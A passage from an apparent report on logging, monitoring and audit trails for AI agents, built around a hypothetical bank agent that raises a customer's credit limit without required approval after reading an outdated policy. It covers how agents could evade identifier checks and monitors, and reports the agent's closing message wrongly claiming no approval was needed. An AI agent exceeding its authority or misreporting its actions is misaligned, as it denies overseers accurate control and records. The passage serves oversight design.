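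They have already changed often. Greptime (2026), a vendor's blog, lists additions or changes in each of five successive releases. The span for document retrieval, which matters most in the bank's case, arrived only in the fourth, version 1.40. OpenTelemetry also asks tools that use version 1.36 or earlier to keep emitting the old names until their users choose the new ones. One of the bank's agents might therefore record the model's supplier under `gen_ai.system` and another under `gen_ai.provider.name`. A search for one name would silently miss the other agent's runs, and an engineer could easily conclude that they never happened.

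With current instrumentation, the run that raised the customer's limit would produce about ten spans, one covering the whole run and the others nested inside it.

| Step | Span | Metadata | Content that the bank may have left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's software starts the agent | `invoke_agent credit-limit-agent` | Agent's name and version, duration | Instructions to the agent |
| The language model asks for the customer's file and receives it | `chat`, then `execute_tool read_customer_file` | Model, token counts, tool name | Prompt, customer's file |
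| The model asks for a score and receives it | `chat`, then `execute_tool score_customer` | Model, token counts, tool name | Data for the scoring model, score of 0.90 |
| The model asks for the lending policy, and the software searches for it | `chat`, then `retrieval lending-policies` | Model, token counts, name of the document store | Search query, list of documents found |
| The model reads the policy and requests the new limit | `chat` | Model, token counts | Policy text with the £10,000 threshold, any reasoning text |
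| The account system raises the limit | `execute_tool set_credit_limit` | Tool name, no error | Customer's number, new limit of £6,000 |
| The model writes a closing message | `chat` | Model, token counts | The message |

The name of each `chat` span would also include the model's name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* distinguishes the model that the bank requested from the one that responded, giving the example of a request for `gpt-4` that `gpt-4-0613` answers. The bank would need the more specific name to rerun the case later. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also calls for an attribute with the agent's own version on the outermost span whenever the version is available.

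The table's last column, which matters more for this investigation, shows the requirement level that OpenTelemetry gives each attribute. The levels run from "Required" down to "Opt-In", which means that the software omits the attribute unless someone switches it on. The model's instructions, input messages and output messages are all Opt-In, as are the search query and the list of retrieved documents. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the full list of attributes, also warns that the arguments and results of tool calls may contain sensitive information, so a cautious bank would probably leave those out as well. The same list has an attribute for the number of tokens the model used for reasoning, so the bank might have a record of how long the agent's reasoning was but not of the text itself.

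With the default settings, this trace does not identify the outdated policy. The retrieval span shows that the agent searched a store called `lending-policies` and that the search succeeded.

If the bank switches on the list of documents, each entry should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score, but the conventions do not name a field for the version. The identifier is enough if every version of the policy has its own. But if the bank replaced the text under the same identifier and the search index still held the old copy, the entry would look correct. The relevance score would not reveal the error either, because it measures how well a document matches the query, and an old policy on approval thresholds matches a question on that topic roughly as well as the new one.

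The policy's text also appears in the input messages of the next `chat` span, since the model had to read it. If the bank records those messages, an investigator can find the £10,000 threshold there. But OpenTelemetry allows tools to truncate messages, so a long policy might lose the relevant clause.

Kalman's point about identical outputs applies here. The agent may have retrieved the old policy and followed it correctly, or it may have retrieved the current policy and ignored it. On the default settings, both runs produce a successful search, a successful limit change and no request for approval. The bank has to remove a document in the first case, but in the second its agent disregards rules and should probably be suspended.

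A short attribute recording the policy's version would distinguish the two cases. The conventions do not name a field for this, or for approval or authority, so the bank would have to define its own. Privacy is a good reason to keep a customer's file out of telemetry, but a lending policy's version number is not personal data.

*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely by the vendor of the governance product it describes, says the tree of spans makes it easy to trace the source of any hallucination or policy violation. That is true only if someone has recorded the source. The paper is more convincing when it separates observability, which describes what a system did, from governance, which sets what it may do. Even a perfect trace of the bank's run, for example, would not have stopped the limit change.

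The trace also has to be kept, but storage costs money, so many operators keep only a fraction of their traces. Some choose which ones at the start of a run. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that tools should supply at that point because they can affect the choice: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of them shows that the agent is about to raise a limit above £5,000. A rule applied after the run could keep every such trace, provided that the trace includes the new limit.

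A sample of traces can be adequate for noticing faults but nearly useless for explaining a particular decision. Suppose the bank keeps a random 5% of traces and the old policy affected 40 customers. The chance that it kept at least one of their traces is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87%, so it would probably have some evidence of a general problem. But if one of the 40 complains, the chance that the bank has her trace is only 5%.

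### Where the analogy with control theory fails

Kalman's test starts from an agreed list of what the state contains, and no such list exists for the bank's agent. The state might include the conversation so far, the contents of the document store, the customer's account and the language model's activations, which some researchers would treat as another kind of telemetry. Nobody has manageable equations for how the state changes from step to step either. Without them, nobody can prove mathematically that a given set of spans and attributes is enough to determine the state.

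The bank can still use the reasoning behind the test. Before it launches an agent, it can list the facts that overseers will need, such as which policy applied. For each fact, it can then try to devise two runs that differ in that fact but would leave the same trace. Anyone who tried this with the approval rule would probably have thought of the two explanations above and noticed the missing version number. This check takes little effort, but it does not prove that a trace is sufficient, since people will fail to think of some pairs.

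Another difference is randomness. The same cart state always gives the same sensor readings. A language model usually picks each token at random from probabilities it has computed, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. OpenTelemetry has an attribute for the random seed, a number software can set to make those picks repeatable, but describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result".

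The bank therefore cannot recover a lost trace by running the agent again. A rerun produces new steps and new reasoning text, which may differ from the originals in the respect that matters. Reruns with the old and the current policy could still show that the policy was the likely cause, but an auditor would have no record of the original run.

Control engineers do deal with randomness. The Kalman filter estimates a system's state from noisy readings by weighing each new reading against a prediction. It needs a model of the system and of how large the errors tend to be. Nobody has a comparably simple model of how a language model's choices vary with its prompt.

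The reasons for missing outputs also differ. An engineer usually lacks a sensor because it would be expensive or the measurement is impractical. The bank has the prompts and sends them to its provider, but leaves them out of its telemetry to protect customers. This is a reasonable default for general-purpose tools, whose authors do not know what the prompts will contain. A bank that needs the content could store it separately with tighter access and put only a reference to it in the trace, but it would have to keep the content for as long as the reference.

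Finally, Kalman's observer receives all the readings in one place, whereas the bank's agent runs across several systems and at least two companies. The `chat` span normally comes from the bank's side of the connection, so at best it contains what the bank sent and received, but not what the provider did in between, such as filtering the prompt. OpenTelemetry also warns that `gen_ai.provider.name` may differ from the company that actually provided the model if the request passed through an intermediary.

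### What practitioners told NIST about monitoring and logs

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists scattered logs among the complaints collected for NIST, which published the report in March 2026 as AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks into themes that emerged from the material, and the team classified excerpts from the papers in the same way.

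This produced six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers the quality of the system's outputs and how transparent the system is to people. Security monitoring looks for exposure to attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring checks the system against laws, standards and internal controls. Large-scale impacts monitoring assesses whether the system promotes human flourishing.

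The bank's missing approval is mainly a compliance problem. Compliance and operational monitoring took up a relatively small share of the workshop remarks and the literature. Attendees talked proportionately more about human factors, and the papers dealt more with security. These proportions reflect what people chose to discuss. The researchers present the report as a record of experts' views, and it does not measure how often any kind of monitoring fails.

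Rao and colleagues list "fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure" as a barrier to operational monitoring. Logs are hard to capture and combine when the parts of a system run in different places. Citing research on agents, the report adds that communication delays make it impossible to record the states of all the agents in a large system at the same instant. An investigator who combines several logs may therefore see states that never existed together, such as the account before the change and the document store after it. The parent links in a trace help because they record which operation started which, even when two machines' clocks differ, but they only cover services that pass the identifiers on.

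This barrier appears under operational monitoring, but it may do more damage to compliance. An engineer can often restore a failed service without knowing the whole history. But to show that a limit change lacked approval, the bank has to find the change in one system and no matching approval in another, and it can rely on that result only if it knows the second log is complete.

Other findings concern what to record. One attendee said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and others wanted standards that work across providers. Some thought that organisations underuse the telemetry they already have, particularly for understanding how people use a system. Attendees also worried about the cost of comprehensive monitoring and about how to review system logs without invading users' privacy. The workshops took place before OpenTelemetry added its retrieval span. Common names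 should make logs from different providers easier to combine, but a bank will still have to work out which facts it needs to keep about a credit decision.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question. For traces, the two differ at least partly in how much of the record they need. Monitoring can work with samples and summaries, while an audit of one customer's limit needs the complete record of one run, including whatever the provider logged. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work that found that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information about a deployed system. They also note that privacy commitments to business customers can prevent a company from sharing its logs, so the missing part of the bank's trace may exist without the bank having a right to see it.

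## What visibility covers and who is entitled to see the records

Whether the bank may see its provider's logs is a question about visibility, and better instrumentation at the bank will not settle it. When an operations team says it has visibility into a system, it usually means that the system is listed in an inventory or shown on a dashboard. In the governance sense, which Chan and colleagues use, visibility also includes what outside parties, such as regulators and the companies whose tools the agent calls, can see.

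The credit-limit agent could appear prominently on the lending team's dashboard without the risk department, the regulator or the customer knowing that it exists. A regulator could also hold a full list of the bank's agents while nobody at the bank monitors any of them.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the law and economics of delegation to AI agents. Someone who delegates a task usually knows less about how it is going than whoever performs it, and monitoring is a standard remedy. Kolt doubts that the usual monitoring will work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale, and argues that visibility will need new technical and legal infrastructure.

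### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs

Chan and colleagues assess three kinds of infrastructure, though they call for more research before anyone adopts them widely.

An agent identifier shows the parties to an interaction that an AI agent is involved, and possibly which one. It might be a watermark on an image, or a header, which is a line of data sent with a request to another program. Someone has to decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can read it, and whether it specifies the particular agent.

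The identifier can also link to what Chan and colleagues call an agent card. The card might contain test results and past incidents for the underlying model, the goals, tools and permissions of this particular agent, and the names of its user and developers. At the bank, the account system would receive the identifier with the request to raise the limit, and could reject the request if the card did not include permission to change limits. Because the card describes the agent rather than a particular run, it would not show that the agent had just read an outdated policy.

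Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's actions as they happen, and can block them or hold them until someone confirms them. Either the company that runs the agent or the company whose tool it calls can do the checking. Because the decision has to be immediate, the method works best for breaches of clear rules, such as using a forbidden tool, leaking sensitive data or exceeding a usage cap. An alert on unapproved limits above £5,000 would be one such monitor, but whoever wrote it would have to take the threshold from the current policy. A monitor that looked up the threshold in the same document store as the agent could have found £10,000 and let the increase through.

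Some problems only show up across several agents. Thousands of agents moving money quickly between accounts could overload a system, even though one doing so may be harmless. When agents collude on prices, the only sign might be that their prices move together. A monitor can use identifiers to work out which agents dealt with each other.

A monitor does not have to store what it reads. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes harmful messages without keeping a record of the chat. In 2024, some cloud companies offered business customers such arrangements, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. A bank with confidential files has good reason to want these terms, but the provider will then have little or nothing to give an investigator who asks about a run from last month.

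Activity logs are stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs. The company that runs the agent can record all of them, so its logs are better for understanding how a tool affected the agent. A tool provider sees only the requests that reach its own tool, but its logs are better for understanding what agents are doing to that tool. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping more detailed logs when the risk is higher, ranging from summaries or samples to a full record of everything the agent did.

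They also want some logs to be kept after the agent is retired. Suppose the bank replaces the credit-limit agent in spring, and the first customers fall behind on their payments in autumn. Investigators will need the old agent's logs, and if the new agent inherited its memory, they may have to combine them with the new agent's logs.

### Agents that run outside a central provider

These measures are easiest to apply when one company sits between the user and the model. Chan and colleagues use "deployer" to mean whoever runs an AI system and serves it to users, so the provider of the bank's language model is a deployer. A deployer can already see the inputs and outputs, so it can attach identifiers, monitor activity and keep logs. In 2024, Chan and colleagues expected deployers to run a substantial share of agents, partly because the most capable models were available only through them.

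A user who runs an open model on a private machine bypasses all of this. A user can also assemble an agent from parts hosted by several companies, none of which sees enough to recognise what the agent is for. In either case, identifiers and logs exist only if the user creates them.

The paper considers two other points of control. Companies that rent out computing power could detect very large deployments by the resources they use, and ask the customer for proof that visibility measures are in place. This would probably miss a single agent, even one that could do great damage. Tool providers could refuse agents that lack an acceptable identifier. This would also cover small deployments, but an agent can get round it by using a website as a person would. Tests that distinguish people from software might help, as might identity checks for high-risk actions, but Chan and colleagues recognise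 that agents could use forged or stolen documents.

If the lending team had run its agent on a downloaded model on one of the bank's own servers, no outside provider would have logs. The account system would still have received the request to raise the limit, so it is a good place to look for undeclared agents. This check would miss an agent that used an employee's login, because the change would look like the employee's.

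Stronger enforcement makes the drawbacks worse. If an agent handles someone's shopping, correspondence and money, a log of what the agent does is nearly a log of what the person does. It is also easier to collect, because everything passes through one company. Chan and colleagues point out that a handful of companies dominate the market for computing power, so surveillance through them would cover much of society. If useful tools accepted only agents from certified companies, users would feel pressure to choose those companies, even ones that logged too much or supported the user's language poorly.

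One remedy they suggest is to limit access separately by detail and by quantity. A regulator might see totals, records without names, or identifiable records. It might be able to open all of them, only those that match an approved search, or only specific ones for which it has given a compelling reason. The bank's regulator could then receive monthly totals of the limits agents had raised, and would need a reason to open one customer's record. They also suggest voluntary standards, with free certification for independent developers. They acknowledge that this might not provide visibility into malicious use, though it would help honest developers stay independent of the large companies.

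The privacy objection is much weaker when a bank uses an agent for its own business. Disclosing that the lending team runs such an agent, or listing its permissions, reveals nothing about anyone's private life. The agent's logs do contain customer data that needs protection, and data about staff that needs some protection.

### How many agents the bank can examine

British financial firms have taken up agents quickly. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on a survey published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. Of 196 respondents, 86% used AI. Among the 105 that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. These results describe only the participating firms. They also measure only the use of agents, and a firm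 that has deployed agents may not be able to list them all.

Identifiers seem to be at an earlier stage. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA wants firms to prepare for customers who send their own agents, and to work out how to recognise an agent, what consents exist and what the agent may do. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that the FCA plans a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. An agent card would contain much of this information, so British banks apparently do not have a common one yet.

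A bank can measure its visibility in the everyday sense with simple arithmetic. Suppose 40 agents are running, the bank's register lists 28 of them, and 21 of those 28 emit traces. The share that the risk department can examine is

$$\frac{28}{40} \times \frac{21}{28} = \frac{21}{40} = 52.5\%$$

Even perfect traces would not raise this figure, because the department would still know nothing about what 19 agents had done. Some of the 12 unregistered agents may emit traces too, but the department has no reason to look for them.

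A dashboard built from the register would show 75%, because the unregistered agents are missing from the total as well as from the traces. The figure would rise if a team removed an untraced agent from the register and kept running it. The bank therefore needs a count of its agents that does not come from the register.

One method comes from ecologists, who use it to estimate animal populations. Suppose the security team lists every agent that used one of the bank's access keys for language models last month. It finds 20, of which 14 are on the register. If the register covers the same 70% of all agents, the total is about

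$$\frac{28 \times 20}{14} = 40$$

The two lists together name 34 agents, so an estimated total of 40 leaves about six on neither list. The estimate assumes that being on one list does not change an agent's chance of being on the other, which is doubtful here. A team that skips the register may also skip official keys, in which case the true total is higher than 40.

Counting agents equally can also mislead, because an agent that drafts meeting notes counts as much toward the 52.5% as one that changes credit limits. If ten of the 40 can alter a customer's account and the risk department can examine three of those, coverage is 30% among the agents whose mistakes would do the most harm. Sampling reduces coverage further. If the bank keeps a random 5% of traces and all 40 agents are equally busy, the chance that the department can examine any given run is about 2.6%.

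### What European law requires, and for whom

The EU AI Act gives different parties different information. The bank in the example lends in pounds, so suppose it also uses the agent for customers in Ireland, where the Act applies. Under the Act, a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is the system's provider. The bank built the agent, so it is probably both the provider and the deployer, while the company behind the language model supplies a component.

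The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law covers. The duties will apply to a system already in service on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly.

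| Rule | Who has the duty | What it provides | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically | Observability |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Logs that survive for at least six months | Observability |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Instructions for the deployer, including how to collect and interpret logs | Observability and explainability |
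| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, through the design; deployer, through its staff | The means for overseers to follow, interpret and stop the system | Observability and explainability |
| AI Act, Article 21 | Provider | Logs for an authority that makes a reasoned request | Visibility |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | An explanation for the person whom a decision affects | Explainability |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | The organisation that controls the personal data | An account of the logic of an automated decision for the person concerned | Explainability |

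Article 12 is about what the system is able to record. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists the three purposes of the logs: to help detect risks and substantial modifications, to let the provider monitor the system after its release, and to let the deployer monitor its operation. For most systems, the article leaves the provider to work out which events serve those purposes.

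The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a credit decision, the closest equivalents of the database, the input and the verifiers would be the policy version, the customer's data and the officer who approved the limit. The Act does not list these for credit, although two of them would have exposed the bank's fault.

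Articles 19 and 26(6) require logs to be kept for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, which may mean keeping them for longer. Six months would often be too short for a loan, because a customer may see nothing wrong with a higher credit limit until a year later, when she cannot repay what she borrowed.

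Both articles cover only the logs that a company controls. The bank has to keep its own traces, but that duty does not entitle it to see what the language model's provider recorded. Article 25 is more useful here because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's provider needs to comply. The bank should therefore ask for the model provider's logs when it negotiates the contract, because it will have much less leverage after an incident.

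Under Article 13, the instructions must describe how to collect and interpret the logs and, where applicable, what the system can do to explain its output. For the bank, this would mostly mean developers writing instructions for the lending team. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that overseers can understand its limits and monitor it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 gives the customer access to a log.

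Article 86 gives her the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision, which goes further than explaining the score. It covers decisions that are based on the output of most Annex III systems and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The threshold in the old policy was arguably a main element of the decision to raise her limit, and the bank could mention it only if its records had captured it. In this case, her right to an explanation therefore depends on observability.

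Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other high-risk duties, and it is less clear that the postponement covers it. A bank could argue that the article applies to no systems before December 2027 because the rules that classify systems as high-risk have not started to apply.

The GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In case C-203/22, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed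 the outcome, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company claiming this protection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. An authority may therefore examine details of a scoring model that the customer never receives.

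This right applies to decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. An earlier ruling extended the idea of such a decision to include a score that another company draws strongly on. The bank's mistake may therefore have strengthened the customer's position, because a lending officer's genuine approval could have taken the decision outside the rule. But from a counterfactual about her personal data, she would learn that a lower income would have kept her limit at £2,000. That answer could satisfy the Court's test without disclosing the outdated threshold, because the policy is not personal data about her.

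For the bank's customers in Britain, EU rulings from after 2020 do not bind the courts, which may still take them into account.

### The logging standards

Companies will want more specific requirements than Article 12 provides, and standards bodies are drafting two documents to supply them. Smith (2026) explains how they fit together in *Two standards, one architecture*. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard, contains the technical foundations. The European prEN 18229-1 builds on it and maps its requirements to the AI Act. A company that follows the finished European standard would be presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act.

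Neither text was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. The draft ballot on the international text ran from November 2025 to February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). The text had since reached the final draft stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the European draft, went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026.

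According to VDE's summary of the international draft as it stood in late 2025, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention would all trigger logging. The entries would cover errors, the system's responses to them, times, components and, where privacy permits, users. Only logs required by regulation or law would be stored long term. The draft does not prescribe a fixed format, but an annex provides a sample data structure.

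A log built around this list would not automatically show that the credit-limit run lacked approval. The run had no errors, so the error fields would be empty, and no officer intervened, so nothing would trigger an entry for human oversight. The provider would have to recognise in advance that the log should include the policy version and the approval status.

The European draft's table of contents includes requirements for identifying which events to log and for continually reassessing that choice, along with sections on events that indicate hazards, events that indicate substantial modifications and events that help the deployer monitor the system. A provider that followed this process carefully would probably consider what happens when a policy changes, but it could miss the question, and the system's log would then omit the fact that mattered. Both standards are about observability, and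 neither would help the risk department find an agent that the lending team had not declared.

### What the UK regulator expects

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its financial regulator, the FCA, applies general rules on governance and the treatment of customers. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, industry engagement and AI Lab. It includes 20 short case studies. The FCA describes the examples as "illustrative, non-exhaustive" (quoted in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking*, 2026).

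The paper creates no duty to keep a register of agents. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA proposes no new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones in proportion to the risk. The advice to draw up an inventory comes from lawyers. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms map where they use AI or depend on it through suppliers, because otherwise they cannot judge which controls are proportionate. It also expects the regulator to ask who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable.

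The regulator's criticisms suggest why a list alone would not be enough. According to National Law Review, some firms had deployed AI tools before they had clear governance, and they had no clear route for escalating risks when they emerged. Others had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving new uses, which left gaps in documentation and in what an auditor could check. With a formal approval step before launch, someone outside the lending team would have seen the credit-limit agent and might have asked how policy changes would reach it.

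For customers, the FCA asks for something closer to explainability, though in a modest form. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA accepts that firms cannot always explain a complex system in technical detail, but wants customers to understand when a firm is using AI, what part the AI plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. This information would not necessarily tell a customer why her own score was high.

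A second document, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), followed in November and sets out expectations for firms and technology providers that develop or deploy agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* quotes the FCA's demand that firms show that they understand their systems, how autonomous those systems are, and the controls needed to manage the risks in real time. A bank cannot show this for an agent it does not know about, so a bank with 40 agents will find it hard to meet the demand without something like a register, though no rule requires one by name.

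The regulator is also asking for more information for itself. Legal 500 reports that the existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. One unapproved limit of £6,000 would probably not count as significant, but several hundred might. To find out how many there were, the bank would need to count the increases above £5,000 that its agents made without approval since the policy changed, including those made by agents missing from its register.

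## What a decision trail must contain

To count those increases, the bank must match each one with the approval rule in force that day and any officer's approval. A trace normally contains neither. For the customer whose limit rose to £6,000, the trace shows that the agent called `set_credit_limit` and that the call succeeded. A decision trail also shows who allowed the agent to change limits and which rule it applied.

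A decision trail needs its own identifier because decisions and runs do not always correspond one to one. An agent that reviews 200 customers overnight makes 200 decisions in one run, while an agent that stops to ask for approval on Friday and continues on Monday makes one decision over two runs. Traces supply part of the trail, but the rest has to come from the systems where the bank keeps its permissions, policies and approvals.

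### Origins in data provenance and administrative law

Scientists keep provenance records, which show where data came from and what happened to it, so that others can reproduce their results. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed using the same methods to hold organisations to account for automated decisions. The record would cover the chain of inputs that led to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects, which together they call the decision pipeline.

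They were mainly worried about systems that pass data to one another across company boundaries, where each operator usually can't track the data once it leaves. A faulty sensor can then cause a bad decision in a system whose operator doesn't know the sensor exists. The bank's outdated policy caused a similar problem, since the people who maintained the document store may not have known that an agent was reading from it. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) includes workflow state among the things to record. For the bank, this would cover whether an approval was outstanding.

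*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes a second idea from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A court reviewing such a decision mostly examines whether the process was lawful, not whether the outcome was right. Officials must consider the relevant information, ignore irrelevant information and avoid relying on factual errors. They may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else. They have no general duty to give reasons, and a court can often find fault with a decision without an account of the official's thinking.

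Cobbe and colleagues argue that reviewers can examine automated decisions in a similar way in both companies and government, although they do not propose holding companies to the legal standards for public bodies. A reviewer of the £6,000 limit would check whether the agent had authority to raise it and applied the right policy, without needing to settle whether the customer deserved it.

Their framework covers four stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation), so the records would include why the bank wanted the agent and what later audits found. For the decision-making stage, the framework requires a record of what actually happens, because daily practice tends to differ from written procedure. The bank's rule requiring approval above £5,000, for example, is not evidence that anyone approved this limit.

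They also warn against recording everything, and would keep only information that is accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to whoever may demand an account. Keeping too little is risky too, since an incomplete record can lead an investigator to the wrong part of the process.

A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus includes auditability among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. The agent's developer should record inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. The deployer should adapt the logging to its own circumstances, protect it against tampering and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, the operator of the coordinating software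 should keep their trails consistent.

The bank built its own agent, so it would have nearly all of these duties. The guidance's list of what developers should record does not mention policy versions or approvals, although other principles in the same report cover identity and human oversight. A bank that recorded only the items on the list could therefore still miss its fault.

### The fields

Nine fields would cover what the bank needs. The first is the request: who asked for what, and when. Suppose the customer used the bank's app to ask for a limit of £6,000. If the customer had asked for £4,000 instead, the same tool calls would contain a different mistake. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, describes a design pattern for agents that links every action to the request that triggered it. Without this link, an investigator could not tell whether the agent had exceeded its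 instructions.

The trail should also record the agent's identity and the authority delegated to it. A login shows only that the account system accepted the agent's credentials, so the trail should name the person who granted the permission and state what it covers and when it expires. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) similarly includes the scope of delegation, tool permissions and revocation in the governance of agents. If one agent passes work to another, the trail needs an entry for each handover, because the second agent may have broader permissions than the first.

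The trail should record the versions of the scoring model, the language model and the agent's instructions. Staff can edit those instructions as easily as any other document. An agent told to "follow the lending policy" may behave differently from one told to "refer any doubtful case to an officer", even if both use the same model.

The bank has to preserve the retrieved data as the agent received it, not just a link to the customer's file, because her salary in the file may have changed by the time anyone investigates. The trail should also list every document the search returned, so that an investigator can distinguish a fault in the document store from a bad choice by the agent.

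The policy version should have its own field because the policy is also the standard for judging the decision. The field should record both the version the agent applied and the version in force at the time. The version in force should come from the bank's official policy library rather than the document store the agent searched, because an error in that store could make both values wrong in the same way.

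The options available are the other actions the agent could have taken, such as refusing the request or referring it to a lending officer. The trail can record as fact which tools the agent had, but why it chose one is much less certain, since the evidence is usually its reasoning text, which may not reflect how it made the choice. The list of tools is still useful because it can show that the design was at fault, for example if the agent had no tool for requesting approval.

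The action field should contain the exact change, including the old and new limits, and the account system's response. Without the old limit, nobody will know what to restore.

When a person approves or overrides a decision, the trail should record who they were, when they acted, and what information was on the screen. An officer who saw only a score of 0.90 had less basis for approval than one who also saw the policy. The trail should also include an explicit entry when there was no approval, because a blank could mean either that nobody approved the change or that the approval system was offline when the software compiled the record.

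The outcome is often known much later than the other fields. Cobbe and colleagues would record the steps that put a decision into effect and the consequences that follow. The bank should therefore add to the trail when the customer borrows, complains or has her limit corrected.

### The full record for the £6,000 decision

The dates and version numbers below are invented, like the rest of the case.

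| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Customer asks for a limit of £6,000; 9 June 2026, 14:01 | Bank's app |
| Identity and delegated authority | `credit-limit-agent`, version 2.3, acting for the lending team; on 2 March, the lending manager allowed it to change limits in line with the lending policy | Permissions register |
| Model and prompt versions | Language model, with its exact release; agent's instructions, version 14; scoring model, version 7 | Agent software and model provider |
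| Retrieved data | Copy of the customer's file; score of 0.90; one policy document, lending policy version 3 | Tool results |
| Policy version | Applied: version 3, approval above £10,000. In force: version 4 since 1 June, approval above £5,000 | Tool results; policy library |
| Options available | Refuse, raise the limit, refer to a lending officer | Agent's list of tools |
| Action | Limit raised from £2,000 to £6,000; 9 June 2026, 14:02 | Account system |
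| Human approval or override | No approval on file; agent's closing message states that the policy did not require one | Approval system; agent's output |
| Outcome | New limit active; customer notified; no correction so far | Account system |

The policy version reveals the fault. The new limit is above the threshold in force but below the one the agent applied, so the agent skipped an approval that the bank required. The approval field alone would not have shown this, because it would also be empty for a limit of £4,000, which needs no approval.

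The retrieved data then shows where to look for the cause. The search returned only version 3, so the bank should repair the document store before it blames the model. If the search had also returned version 4, the bank would have to find out why the agent used version 3.

If the trail had contained only the agent's conclusion, "policy check passed", it would have hidden the fault. A trail must contain both the agent's conclusions and the facts behind them, and label which is which. Even the complete record does not explain why the document store still held version 3 a week after the change; that explanation would be in the store's maintenance records, if they were kept.

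### Linking decisions in a provenance graph

A table is convenient for one decision, but an investigation often has to follow a document or a permission through many of them. A provenance graph makes this easier by storing the links between documents, permissions and decisions. The main standard for such graphs is the World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013).

PROV has three kinds of node. The documentation for prov, a software library that implements the standard, quotes their definitions. An entity is a thing, such as a document, with some fixed aspects. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. The lending team and the AI agent are therefore both agents in a PROV graph.

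| Relation | Example from the bank |
|---|---|
| `used` | The run used version 3 of the lending policy |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | The £6,000 limit was the product of the run |
| `wasAttributedTo` | The £6,000 limit is the work of the credit-limit agent |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | Version 4 of the policy is a revision of version 3 |
| `actedOnBehalfOf` | The credit-limit agent worked for the lending team |

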